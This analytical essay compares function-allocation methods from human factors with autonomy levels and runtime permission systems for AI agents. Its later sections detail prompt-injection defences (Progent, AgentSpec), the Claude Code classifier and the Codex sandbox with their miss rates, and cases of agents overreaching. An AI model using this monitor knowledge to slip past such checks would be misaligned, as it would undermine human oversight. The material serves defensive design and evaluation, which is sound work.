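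The Fitts list also leaves out much of the context, including fatigue, time pressure, job satisfaction, learning, cost, the links between tasks, and the organisation around them. De Winter and Dodou quote Hancock and Scallen's objection that designers never know enough about a situation to describe every task in the list's terms. Adding the missing variables makes a method more complete but harder to apply, and usually narrows the range of systems it covers.

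Pulliam and colleagues thought the main obstacle was the lack of an accepted general method and of a professional tradition of using one. Price and Pulliam compare function allocation with engineering design, where engineers rely on their profession's knowledge of past successes and failures, which human factors specialists did not have for function allocation.

These explanations are all plausible, but none of these works tests them against each other, and some facts don't fit them well. If the main obstacle was the lack of a method, the 1983 method should have helped, yet the NATO group still found the techniques weak several years later. If designers rejected the methods for being crude, it is odd that they preferred the Fitts list, the crudest one. The list's popularity suggests that effort mattered more than quality, since a designer can apply it without data, a psychologist or 19 sub-steps.

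Some of the neglect of function allocation probably also reflects a wider gap between designers and the people who write methods for them. Stolterman (1992), in *How System Designers Think About Design and Methods*, interviewed 20 system designers about their skills and methods. Their answers often contradicted basic assumptions behind the design methods of the time, especially assumptions about how rational design proceeds. He concluded that people who create methods need to understand existing practice if they want practitioners to accept the results. His subject was system design generally. This helps the pessimist's case, because a general cause is more likely to affect autonomy schemes for AI agents than one peculiar to the control rooms of the 1980s.

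### Two defences of function allocation

De Winter and Dodou deny that the Fitts list failed. They treat it as a scientific theory, meant to explain or predict how designers divide work between people and machines, and judge it on six criteria, including simplicity, plausibility and how well it describes real systems. In aviation, robotics and driving, machines mostly collect data and handle routine control, while people diagnose problems, plan and decide, which roughly matches the list. Fuld wrote in 2000 that function allocation "is a useful theory but not a practical method". De Winter and Dodou reply that the purpose of science is to develop theories.

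They also fairly criticize the list's opponents. Researchers who want people and machines to work as a team often reject the question of who does what, but they give no explicit answer to an engineer who must decide whether to automate a particular function.

However, this defence supports the main point of the argument from precedent, because if the list describes what designers would have done anyway, it has not changed what they do. The description is also hard to disprove. De Winter and Dodou say that designers automate a function when the machine surpasses the person, but they count precision, power, speed and cost as performance, and almost any decision to automate will look like the machine doing better on one of those. Fitts himself was less generous in 1962, when he called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

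Autonomy levels for agents could survive in the same way. Researchers and salespeople might describe products by the five user roles for decades without anyone using the roles to decide what an agent may do. Citation counts are therefore a poor measure of whether a scale works.

The other defence is that people used function allocation badly. In *Function allocation in complex systems* (2013), Challenger, Clegg and Shepherd argue that the field has focused too narrowly on decisions about individual tasks. They want function allocation to be an explicit early stage of design that draws on evidence and uses the language of risk. They also want the people who commission, pay for, build and use the system to take part, working through possible scenarios and revising their decisions.

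If Challenger, Clegg and Shepherd are right, the neglect was avoidable, and a scheme for agents that starts early and involves the right people could do better. The ExxonMobil procedure, which centres on accountability and risk, comes fairly close to this advice. But much of the advice was not new in 2013. Pulliam and colleagues had called for a mixed team, an early start, repeated cycles of revision and a written record 30 years earlier. Challenger, Clegg and Shepherd still had to ask for an early, explicit stage, which suggests that good advice was not enough to change practice.

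### Which causes apply to AI agents

Missing data is a smaller problem for agents than it was for nuclear plants. Pulliam and colleagues had to predict how operators would perform in a control room that did not exist yet. The developer of an agent can run it on thousands of tasks before release and log its actions afterwards. Ordinary review, for instance, produces the correction rate used in Weber and Taneja's scheme. But the data that is easy to collect is mostly about the agent. To find out how well people check its work, a company has to test them deliberately, perhaps by planting errors, and it may not bother.

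Permissions are also much easier to change than hardware. The online shop could lower its refund agent's limit from $200 to $100 in an afternoon, while giving an automatic function back to operators might mean rebuilding part of a control room. When changes are easy, designers can sometimes find a good division of work by trial and error.

Pulliam and colleagues give the early car as an example. Over some 30 years, several hundred manufacturers put thousands of models on the road, and a new design could go from concept to road test in 6 to 18 months. The designers drove cars themselves, and by the 1920s they had found a satisfactory arrangement of controls without formal human factors work. A nuclear plant, by contrast, takes years to build, its designers don't operate it, and none of them knows the whole system in detail.

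Coding agents have more in common with the early car. Their developers release new versions often and use the agents in their own work, so they should notice quickly when an agent asks them too many questions or too few. Neglecting the formal methods may therefore do less harm there than the pessimist expects. The comparison is weaker for agents that make payments or update public records. Their developers don't usually do those jobs, and the people who suffer from a mistake may never have chosen to use an agent.

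Buyers of agents are in a worse position than developers. A company that buys a finished product can choose only among the controls the vendor has built, so the product's design already fixes much of the division of work. Companies are also still tempted to automate everything the technology allows. ExxonMobil resisted that temptation with its drilling-data agent, but it is only one company, and it has a well-established review process.

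Most autonomy levels share the weakness of the old ordinal lists. An agent at level 4 has more freedom than one at level 3, but the levels don't measure how much more money it will save or lose. Weber and Taneja's correction rates and Shajari's dollar limits are more useful to a manager, but neither paper shows that its measure predicts losses. The problem of missing context also remains, and critics of fixed levels develop this objection much further.

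There is no accepted general method for agents either. "Level 3", for example, means different things in different schemes. Practitioners could build a shared memory of past cases faster than they did for control rooms if companies publish more cases like the branch deletion from Anthropic's internal log. So far, no single scheme looks likely to become the standard.

The schemes for agents probably differ most in how much effort they take. If the Fitts list outlasted its rivals because it was easy to use, the five user roles have a good chance of lasting as a vocabulary, and the schemes that demand evidence will struggle. Software can collect much of that evidence automatically, which it could not do for most of what a team had to consider in 1983. But someone still has to choose the thresholds and investigate the failures.

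Researchers long ago had the idea of letting the level of automation rise and fall, so this feature does not set the newer schemes for agents apart from function allocation. In the regulator's review, all the sources that discuss keeping people in the loop favour a division of work that changes with conditions. One method for an assembly job, for example, gives a robot more tasks when its human partner slows down or makes too many errors, and returns them when the person recovers. Most of the literature also recommends a moderate level of automation, around steps 5 and 6 of the undersea scale, where a person approves each action or has time to stop it.

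The newer proposals for agents therefore repeat much of what function allocation researchers already recommend. Like those recommendations, they lack field evidence.

### From design methods to operating rules

The precedent fits best for schemes that a busy team can skip, such as the risk classification form of Liu and colleagues, the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose, and any procedure a company writes for its own reviewers. Defence projects likewise went ahead without the system-wide allocation that the regulations required. These schemes will most likely be neglected unless a customer or a regulator insists on seeing the result.

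Designers had to do extra work to use an allocation method, whereas users have to do something to get rid of a permission prompt. That may only mean spending a few seconds changing a setting, so prompts are still easy to bypass. But the best explanation for the neglect of the old methods, that they were too much trouble, leads to a different prediction for prompts. Because the prompts themselves cause the trouble, users have a reason to switch them off or stop paying attention to them.

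The older literature has a little evidence about this kind of behaviour. Price and Pulliam write that operators and pilots repeatedly defeated their automated systems to take manual control. Pulliam and colleagues add that some users kept doing by hand what the system was supposed to do automatically. A programmer who turns off an agent's prompts is instead giving the machine more to do, but in both cases users change a division of work that doesn't suit them. Neither report gives figures for how often this happened, so the evidence is a reason to expect some bypassing of agents' limits but not a basis for estimating how much.

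Price and Pulliam blame many of these cases on poor allocation during design, and the same could happen with agents. A vendor that never works out which actions need a person's judgment may have its agent prompt users about nearly everything, including commands that only list files. Users then have a good reason to turn the prompts off, and they lose the useful ones too. Neglecting a design method can therefore lead users to bypass an operating rule, even though the rule comes with the product.

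The design work also falls to fewer people now. Each nuclear plant was somewhat different, so each design team had to allocate functions again. Now a few AI companies design the permission systems that very large numbers of people use. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it changed the division of work for many of its users without any of them having to adopt a method. How carefully a vendor decides which actions need approval affects all of its users, for better or worse.

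The older precedent still closely fits organisations that build or configure their own agents. Someone at the online shop has to set the $200 limit above which refunds need an employee's approval, and the agent will run just as smoothly if that person guesses the figure.

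## The case that fixed levels are the wrong tool

Some human factors researchers think the function allocation methods that designers neglected would not have helped. In their view, levels of automation misdescribe how people and machines work together, so an organisation that adopts them will eventually find that they don't fit and drop them. If they are right, persuading more developers to use autonomy levels for AI agents would only spread the mistake.

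Some critics of fixed levels object to any division of work between people and machines, an objection that would also apply to permission tiers and checkpoints. Others object only to placing a whole system on one scale, and want a more detailed division instead. The evidence for this milder objection is much better.

### Complementarity and the substitution myth

Jordan made an early version of the argument in 1963. Two experienced practitioners, Swain and Wohl, had complained that ten years of work had brought the field no closer to a method for allocating functions than the Fitts list had. Jordan blamed the field's concepts. He accepted the facts in every version of the list but argued that it was a mistake to compare people with machines at all.

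To compare a person with a machine, a designer has to describe the person's work in terms that also suit a machine, such as speed and accuracy. But once someone has described a task that precisely, engineers can in principle build a machine that does it better, so the comparison always favours removing the person. Jordan preferred to treat people and machines as complementary, since people can provide the flexibility that machines lack and machines the consistency that people lack.

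This argument is weaker against the Fitts list than it looks, because the list assigned to people the abilities that nobody in 1951 could specify for a machine, such as inductive reasoning. Jordan's picture of machines as consistent but inflexible also fits AI agents badly. An agent that tries another route when a command fails is flexible, and it may handle the same request differently on two occasions. Complementarity therefore gives agent designers less guidance than it gave designers in 1963.

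Dekker and Woods (2002) attacked what they called the substitution myth, the idea that a machine can take over part of a person's work and leave the rest as it was. They argued that the strengths and weaknesses of people and computers aren't fixed, and that automation gives people new ones, often in ways that designers don't expect.

When an agent writes code and a programmer approves it, the programmer has to understand the agent's changes, notice what is missing from them, and remember enough about the project to judge them. Little of this was a separate job when programmers wrote the code themselves, and a label such as "the agent edits, the human approves" doesn't mention it.

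Dekker and Woods concluded that developers should ask how to make automated systems good team players, rather than who does what. Their diagnosis is widely shared, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave a similar warning alongside their four-stage model, but the advice is harder to follow. Lintern replied that engineers and other designers won't take seriously anyone who gives up a concrete interest in function allocation. He has a point, because anyone who ships a coding agent has somehow settled whether it can run a deployment command without approval.

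*Modeling human-automation function allocation* takes a middle position. The designer does assign the work, and that creates the further work of coordinating the people and machines involved. Many of the important effects appear only in detailed simulation or real operation. This position keeps most of what is right in Dekker and Woods's objection, since a designer can choose an allocation and then observe what new work it creates.

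### The Defense Science Board's narrower objection

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) criticised levels without rejecting the allocation of functions between people and machines. It was written by a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The task force reviewed many studies of levels that the Department of Defense had funded, found them "not particularly helpful" to design, and recommended that the department abandon levels altogether. It did so while wanting more autonomy in military systems, not less, and thought that the services were underusing proven functions such as automatic take-off and landing.

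It had several objections:

- A system performs many functions at once. A drone might hold its course automatically while a person interprets the pictures from its camera, so it is at more than one level at the same time.
- The best division of work changes during a mission, for example when the weather worsens or a new target appears.
- Levels draw attention to the computer and away from its operator. Programmers build the functions that the next level requires and neglect the displays that would show operators whether the system is following the mission's priorities. The services then need extra staff to fill the gaps.
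- Planners had misread the original scale. Thomas Sheridan meant it as a vocabulary for describing the interaction at a given moment, and they turned it into a roadmap with each level as a milestone.

The Board's complaint about roadmaps applies to only some schemes for agents. A company that holds its agent at a low level for safety uses the level as a ceiling and has no milestone to reach. The promotion ladders of Weber and Taneja and of Khan and Kumar K S are closer to what the Board disliked, because a team might treat the next level as the goal. But the points about simultaneous functions and changing conditions apply to ceilings too.

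The Board's evidence is mostly the judgment of its members. They blame poorly considered autonomy for unsustainable staffing costs and for some deaths from friendly fire, but they don't compare programmes that used levels with programmes that didn't. Their criticism also isn't entirely independent of Dekker and Woods's. *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (2012), a set of Defense Science Board briefing slides, lists a David Woods among the panel members, almost certainly Dekker's co-author.

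Even so, the Board's remedy is nearly the opposite of theirs. The Board complained that designers often divided work between person and computer implicitly, without examining the consequences for users or for costs. It wanted designers to decide explicitly which cognitive functions each would perform, and it expected the answer to vary with the phase of the mission and the person's echelon, or rank. A vehicle's operator, a team leader and a mission commander each need different things from automation.

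The proposed framework adds five trade-offs for designers to examine. One is between optimality and resilience, because tuning a system to well-understood situations makes its results more precise there but makes the system more brittle elsewhere.

For the online shop's refund agent, this would mean deciding separately what the agent does for the employee who handles single refunds and for the manager who watches the monthly total. The shop would also plan for different phases and check how a rule tuned to ordinary refunds works during a product recall, because a $200 limit that works in an ordinary week may be wrong when thousands of customers have a valid claim at once.

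That describes the problem better than "level 4" does, but it takes much more work. If the older allocation methods failed because they took too much effort, the Board's framework has the same weakness. The Board offered it only as a candidate for the department to refine.

### Airlines that adopted levels and then revised them

Airlines provide the best evidence for the critics, because they wrote levels into their policies and used them. A working group of regulators, industry and researchers interviewed airlines for *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a report published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The airlines' policies varied greatly. Some let pilots use whatever automation they considered appropriate, and others required the highest level possible in the circumstances.

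Several airlines began with a rigid hierarchy of levels of automation. After training pilots on it and using it in service, they concluded that the hierarchy did not exist. They revised their policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination of automated features.

Part of the problem with fixed levels is mathematical. An autopilot steers the aircraft, an autothrottle controls engine power, and a flight director displays guidance that a pilot can follow by hand. If pilots can switch each of these on or off separately, there are eight combinations. Everything on is clearly more automated than everything off, but nobody can say whether automatic steering with manual power is a higher or lower level than manual steering with automatic power. The combinations therefore have only a partial order, meaning that some pairs cannot be ranked, while a scale of levels has to rank every pair.

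The working group also questioned a common rule for emergencies. Some airlines told pilots who were confused about the automation to turn all of it off and fly manually until they understood the situation. The group thought this might be too simple, because in some aircraft it could be better to turn off the autopilot but leave the automatic control of engine power on.

Later guidance in the United States moved in the same direction. ACT ARC, a committee advising the FAA on airline training, noted in *Recommendation 16-10* (2016) that some airlines had simply listed levels and left crews to decide which to use and when. It recommended detailed guidance on each tool and on combinations of tools. The FAA's *AC 120-123* (2022), an advisory circular on managing the flight path, repeats that advice and gives five example combinations for pilots to practise, with the autopilot, autothrottle and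 flight director each on or off.

The retreat was not universal. CAAT's *Guidance Material for Mode Awareness and Energy State* (2023), from Thailand's civil aviation authority, still has a section on the choice of systems or "levels" of automation. The 2013 finding is also limited evidence, because it comes from interviews and the working group doesn't report how many airlines changed their policies or whether their pilots made fewer mistakes afterwards. It shows that experienced users found the levels a poor description, but it doesn't show that the levels did harm.

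Nor did the airlines give up formal policies. They dropped the ranking and kept written rules, and the FAA encourages every airline to have a comprehensive policy. The agency has since returned to something like levels for individual tasks. Officials begin the FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) from the principle that designers automate specific tasks, not the aircraft. They then define four categories:

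- Assistive: the automation helps the pilot perform the task but cannot perform it alone.
- Supervised: the automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it and can take over.
- Alternative: the automation performs the task without supervision, but perhaps not in all conditions, and the pilot performs it the rest of the time.
- Autonomous: the automation performs the task in all conditions, and the pilot has no means of performing it.

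An aircraft can have tasks in several categories at once, which answers the Board's main objection. But the same document disagrees with Dekker and Woods. It advises designers to avoid words such as "teaming", on the grounds that automation is a tool and that describing it as a person can mislead people about its capabilities.

A case from oil drilling is weaker evidence. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 2014 workshop of the Society of Petroleum Engineers. Its drilling automation group had spent five or six meetings reviewing two scales of automation levels, including the one from the undersea study. Clinton Chapman, a chief software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, asked whether anyone at the workshop found the idea useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson asked him to confirm this, Chapman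 replied that levels were an abstraction not "fit for purpose" in designing drilling automation.

The only account of this exchange comes from a critic of levels who was in the room, and silence at a workshop may partly reflect politeness towards the speaker. The practitioners in the group had also only reviewed the scales, so they declined to adopt levels, whereas only the airlines dropped levels after using them.

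### Whether levels predict how people perform

Levels might be worth keeping despite a poor fit if they predicted how well people would perform. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 studies that varied the degree of automation and found a trade-off, which researchers call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. With more automation, people did better at routine work and had a lower workload, but they were less aware of what was happening and performed worse when the automation failed.

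For a coding agent, the effect would mean that a user who stops approving each step gets more done on an ordinary day but copes worse when the agent makes a serious mistake. A company could use that prediction to choose a lower level of autonomy wherever mistakes could do a lot of damage.

Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of the 18 studies used participants other than students, and that those four show no consistent pattern. They report rank correlations, which are +1 if performance rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if there is no consistent relation. For task performance, the correlation was +1 for airline pilots, 0 for air traffic controllers, 0 for active-duty military personnel working through futuristic scenarios, and −0.816 for military personnel doing a task outside their expertise.

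Four studies are too few to show that there is no pattern. The ranking method also counts a difference between levels only if it is statistically significant, so a zero can mean that a study was too small to detect a difference.

Jamieson and Skraaning also ran an experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator. The operators ran test procedures using software with four degrees of automation, starting with manual. More automation had no measurable effect on their performance or workload, and it improved their situation awareness, or grasp of what was going on. In 2019 Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

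In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues concede that their 18 studies included very few real operators in realistic settings. But they deny that the nuclear experiment tested the effect, for five reasons:

- A valve in the plant failed, while the automated procedure software kept working.
- The measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, and not whether they knew the current readings.
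- The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation, as the model predicts.
- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.
- It had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure.

The objection about the valve is the most damaging, because the software in the experiment worked. Working software that helps people manage a fault could easily improve their response to it, but that doesn't show how they respond when the software itself fails. Similarly, an experiment using an agent that made no mistakes couldn't show whether programmers catch an agent's mistakes. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the lumberjack effect, but the 18 studies don't establish it for skilled people in complex jobs either. Wickens and colleagues call that question open.

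Even a confirmed effect would be of limited use to a manager, as the old ordinal comparisons were, because the meta-analysis uses ranks and so shows the effect's direction but not its size.

David Kaber, who had devised a scale of levels with Mica Endsley, defended levels in the exchange that Jamieson and Skraaning joined. By their account, he admits that levels have predicted performance imprecisely and unreliably, but he wants to keep them because they are handy and human factors researchers have nothing better to offer designers. He also points to the car industry's adoption of a scale. He hopes that finer-grained models will predict better.

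Jamieson and Skraaning doubt this, because finer models would need even more data on human performance, which the field has lacked since 1951 and probably lacks the resources to collect. They also argue that critics can reject a theory without supplying a replacement. That seems right for a scientific theory, but a team that releases an agent next month needs some vocabulary for discussing it, and a rough one can be useful even if it predicts nothing. Kaber's defence supports using levels to talk about agents, but it gives no reason to trust a level as evidence that an agent is safe.

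### Which schemes for agents the objection hits

A coding session with an AI agent has the features these critics describe, although none of them was writing about today's agents. In an hour, an agent might read hundreds of files, edit a dozen, run the tests and deploy the result to customers. On the undersea scale, a sensible user might want reading at step 8, where the computer reports only if asked, and editing at step 7, where it always reports afterwards. The same user might want deployment at step 5, where the computer waits for approval. With a single level for the whole session, the agent would either interrupt the user for every file or deploy without approval.

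How badly this affects a scheme depends on what each of its levels covers.

| Scheme | What one level covers | How far the objection applies |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues; Reavis | The whole agent | Strongly |
| Liu and colleagues | The whole agent, as one of up to twelve dimensions | Partly |
| Zheng and colleagues | One application | Little if the application is narrow |
| Khan and Kumar K S | One class of task | Partly, since a task mixes actions |
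| Weber and Taneja | One skill | Little |
| Shajari | The agent under current conditions, beside separate limits on actions and value | Little, except when the level falls |
| Claude Code's permission tiers | One class of action | Hardly at all |

Feng and colleagues' five user roles can accommodate a mixed session only through the approver level's list of risky actions, as with the branch deletion. A buyer would learn from a "level 4" autonomy certificate that the agent sometimes acts alone, but not whether it can deploy code, unless the certifier attached the list. A certificate for a low level is more informative, because an agent that must always share the work with its user can't do much damage unnoticed.

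Zheng and colleagues avoid most of the problem by assigning a level to each application separately. Their drilling-data agent has a narrow job, so one level describes it reasonably well. This may explain why ExxonMobil can use levels in an industry whose automation specialists saw no use for them. The specialists wanted help designing a system, while ExxonMobil uses levels to record how much it will permit a finished one to do. Assigning a single level would work less well for a general assistant with access to email, files and payments.

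Safin and Balta's scale of agency has the same problem that the airlines found. Each level is supposed to include the ones below it, but an agent may be able to make payments (level 5) without being able to search the web (level 3). Their practical controls avoid this problem because each checkpoint applies to one step and each fence to one tool.

Shajari's design lets authority change with conditions, as the Board recommended. But when the evidence stops applying, the level can fall for the whole agent, much like the rule that confused pilots should turn everything off. A trading agent that drops to A1 in a market crash can no longer sell a losing position without a person, perhaps when selling quickly matters most. Weber and Taneja's system demotes one skill and leaves the others unchanged, which is closer to disengaging the autopilot and keeping the automatic engine power.

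Rules for single actions also have problems. The same deployment command may be harmless on a test server and reckless on the evening before a holiday, so a good rule needs a growing list of conditions. Actions that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. An agent allowed to read customer records and send email can leak the records without breaking either rule.

A long list of rules is also harder to understand than a level. The FAA's 2025 framework warns that the combined complexity of many automated tasks can become a significant risk, because the pilot has to predict what all of them will do in time to intervene. Airlines could replace levels with the pilot's choice because they train pilots to use the various combinations. Most users of AI agents have no such training, and few could predict how 60 separate permissions will interact. For them, a few preset modes may be safer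 than complete freedom to choose, even if each mode describes the work imperfectly.

Levels also leave out how several agents and several people should work together. When Jamieson and Skraaning helped to plan highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many automated agents or with a single one that coordinates the rest, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should interact with the automation. They found no useful guidance in the research on levels. A company that runs a team of coding agents has to make similar choices, even after it has set a level for each agent or a rule for each action.

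Dekker and Woods's point about substitution applies to per-action rules as much as to levels. A user who approves only deployments avoids many minor prompts, but has not followed the edits that led up to the deployment. When asked to approve it, that user may know much less about it than someone who had watched the agent work.

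## The case that software enforcement changes the outcome

Allocation methods only produced advice, but a permission rule for an AI agent can be built into the running system. If the online shop's software holds every refund above $200 until an employee approves it, the limit keeps applying without anyone having to remember it. Supporters of runtime enforcement therefore expect that schemes for agents won't be neglected as the older methods were.

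Fitts and colleagues proposed equipment of this kind in 1951. It is much easier to build for an AI agent because everything the agent does already passes through software.

### How a rule acts on an action

An AI model can't pay a refund or delete a file by itself. It produces a tool call, which is a structured request containing the name of a tool and the values to use, and an ordinary program carries out the request. Enforcement software sits between the two. For a refund of $250, it works as follows:

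1. The agent proposes a call to the refund tool, with the customer's account and the amount.
2. The enforcement software intercepts the call and looks up the rules for that tool.
3. It compares the values in the call with the conditions in the rules, and finds that $250 is above the limit.
4. Depending on the rule, it runs the call, refuses it or passes it to an employee.
5. The agent receives the result, or the reason for a refusal, and continues with its task.

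When the rule is fixed like this, the model has no part in steps 2 to 4. Neither a persuasive argument from the agent nor a malicious instruction in a customer's email can change the limit. But the rule covers only the calls that pass through the software. If the agent could also write directly to the shop's payment database, the shop would need a second check there.

Much of this design comes from access control, the part of computer security that governs who may use which resource. Shajari traces the design to earlier work such as XACML, a standard that separates writing a policy, making decisions under it and enforcing those decisions.

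### Permissions written in a policy language

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules for agents. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The rule applies to every transfer and asks the user to confirm unless the recipient is a verified family member, so the agent can pay the user's son Bob at once but must wait for confirmation before paying a new colleague with the same name. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action, or make the model re-examine its plan.

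The checks took almost no time. Loading a rule took about 1.4 milliseconds and checking its conditions took less than 3, while the agents ran for 10 to 25 seconds on average. In tests without the rules, an agent controlling a robot completed up to 79% of hazardous tasks, depending on the category. With the rules on, it completed none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

Wang and colleagues wrote the rules with the test's hazards in mind, which makes the perfect score less impressive. Their rules for a coding agent flagged 333 programs. When the researchers reviewed these as a user would, they judged 58, about one in six, harmless and let them run.

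A fixed list of rules can't anticipate every task, because sending an email may be necessary for one request and dangerous for another. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore has an AI model draft a policy for each request and revise it as the agent learns more. The policy allows or forbids calls to particular tools with particular argument values, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows.

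Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, sent to the user on Slack. The model proposes three more permissions: to read emails, look up the user's Slack name and send Slack messages. Once the agent has found the name, the model limits the messages to that one recipient. One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. When the agent tries to do so, the software blocks it because no rule allows it to send email. The agent still posts the summary.

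Planted instructions could also mislead the model that drafts the policy. To guard against this, a separate program compares each new policy with the old one. If *A*(*P*) is the set of all calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that it allows nothing the old one didn't. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. In the example, the limit on Slack recipients takes effect at once, but the three added permissions need approval.

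Shi and colleagues tested software enforcement on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Only 6% of the policy changes were expansions.

Most of this benefit, however, came from the model's first draft of the policy, which alone cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. The guarantee about expansions played no part, because the researchers set the system to approve every expansion, imitating a careless user. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. The guarantee therefore depends on the judgment of whoever approves the expansions,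 which brings back the human checkpoint, although for far fewer decisions.

### Claude Code's three tiers

Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code combines fixed rules with a model's judgment. It sorts actions into three tiers: uses of safe tools and actions the user has allowed, edits inside the project, and everything else. A classifier model judges the actions in the third tier.

In Claude Code, the user's own rules apply first and can forbid an action or require a prompt, according to Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*. Changes to a few protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, go to the classifier even when the files are inside the project.

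The classifier judges actions in two stages. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, tuned to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it reasons about the action before making a final decision. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic was concerned that those could lead it to a bad decision. A separate scan checks what the agent reads for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

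The classifier's rules are written in ordinary prose, and Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* ranks them. Nothing overrides a hard denial, such as the rule against sending company data to outsiders. A listed exception or a specific request from the user overrides a soft denial. For example, a request to force-push a named branch authorises a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't.

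After repeated refusals, auto mode pauses to ask the user and resumes once the user approves an action. Users can't change how many refusals trigger this. In March 2026 the software ended an unattended run after that many refusals, but under Anthropic's later documentation the agent continues without the blocked action. That is more convenient for long jobs, but it removes a stop that would have limited an agent that kept trying to do something harmful.

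Administrators can disable auto mode or bypass mode for a whole organisation, and they can forbid particular actions outright. Forbidden actions stay blocked even when a developer turns off the prompts with bypass mode. Soft denials are weaker, because a developer can override the organisation's rule by adding a personal exception.

Software enforcement deals best with one of the five ways to bypass a scheme, the rule that exists only on paper, because the software setting is itself the rule. A ban set by an administrator also makes the scheme harder to switch off. Neither measure helps if a company never writes a rule.

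### Codex starts with a sandbox

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on limiting what a command can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings. The sandbox mode, which the computer's operating system enforces, determines whether the agent's commands have read-only access, can make changes in the project folder, or have full access. The approval policy determines when the agent must ask before acting.

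In the standard preset, Codex can edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking. It needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. A stricter policy allows only read-only commands known to be safe to run without approval. The loosest policy turns off all prompts but can leave the sandbox in place. By default the user answers the prompts, but in Auto-review mode a second AI agent answers them instead.

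| | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, edits inside the project, actions the user has allowed | Almost anything inside the sandbox, including commands |
| Goes to a second model | Most other actions, including most shell commands | Requests to leave the sandbox, and some calls to outside apps |
| If the second model gives no verdict | The action doesn't run | The action doesn't run |
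| What administrators can fix | Banned actions, available modes, trusted systems | Available sandbox modes, network rules, who may review |

Codex and Claude Code would handle some mistakes differently. A command that deletes a day's unsaved work inside the project folder could run unreviewed in Codex, while Claude Code would send it to the classifier. Deleting shared branches requires network access, so Codex would send that command to the reviewer. If Codex's network access is off, the operating system blocks the connection however the agent words the command. Claude Code relies on the classifier for that protection unless the user turns on its optional sandbox.

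*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and the automated reviewer judged the other 720. It refused seven, and the agent then found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The configuration in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* also limits the company's own staff to the read-only and project-folder modes, so they can't give Codex full access.

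### What the error rates mean in practice

Anthropic has published two sets of error rates for its classifier, and OpenAI has published one for its reviewer.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026: 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Claude Code, March 2026: 52 real cases in which the agent overreached | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code, March 2026: 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
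| Claude Code, August 2026: dangerous commands planted in 1,053 test sessions | Missed 11% |
| Claude Code, August 2026: artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Missed 7%, down from 12% before changes |
| Codex, April 2026: requests that users had approved | Refused 0.9% |
| Codex, April 2026: artificial cases of overreach | Missed 9.7% |

The tests differ too much to show which product is safer, or even how much Claude Code improved between March and August. The 17% miss rate is the most realistic, because its 52 cases came from real work, but so few cases also make it the least precise. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic gave no new rate of false blocks in August, so its figures don't show whether the classifier caught more attacks partly by blocking more harmless actions.

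In another test, three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 attacks with planted instructions, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that the classifier helps, because even with the permission checks off, an average of only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.

A low error rate can still mean that most blocks are mistakes. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 5 of them are dangerous. At the March rates, the classifier would:

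- block 0.4% of the 9,995 harmless actions, or about 40;
- catch 83% of the 5 dangerous ones, or about 4, and miss about 1.

Only about one block in 11 would stop a dangerous action. That figure assumes the agent attempts 5 dangerous actions, since Anthropic doesn't publish how often its agent attempts them. If it attempted 50, the classifier would catch about 41 and still block about 40 harmless actions, so roughly half its blocks would be right.

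The same arithmetic explains the second stage. By itself, the first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the real cases of overreach. In the example, it would cause about 850 false blocks. The second stage removes about 810 of them but misses about one more dangerous action in every 20,000 actions. Anthropic's choice is reasonable for ordinary coding, where a false block usually means one retry, but it looks worse for an agent that can shut down a hospital's servers.

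Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the software company Gusto, include a refusal, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, false blocks alone would produce that figure if each session had about 26 actions.

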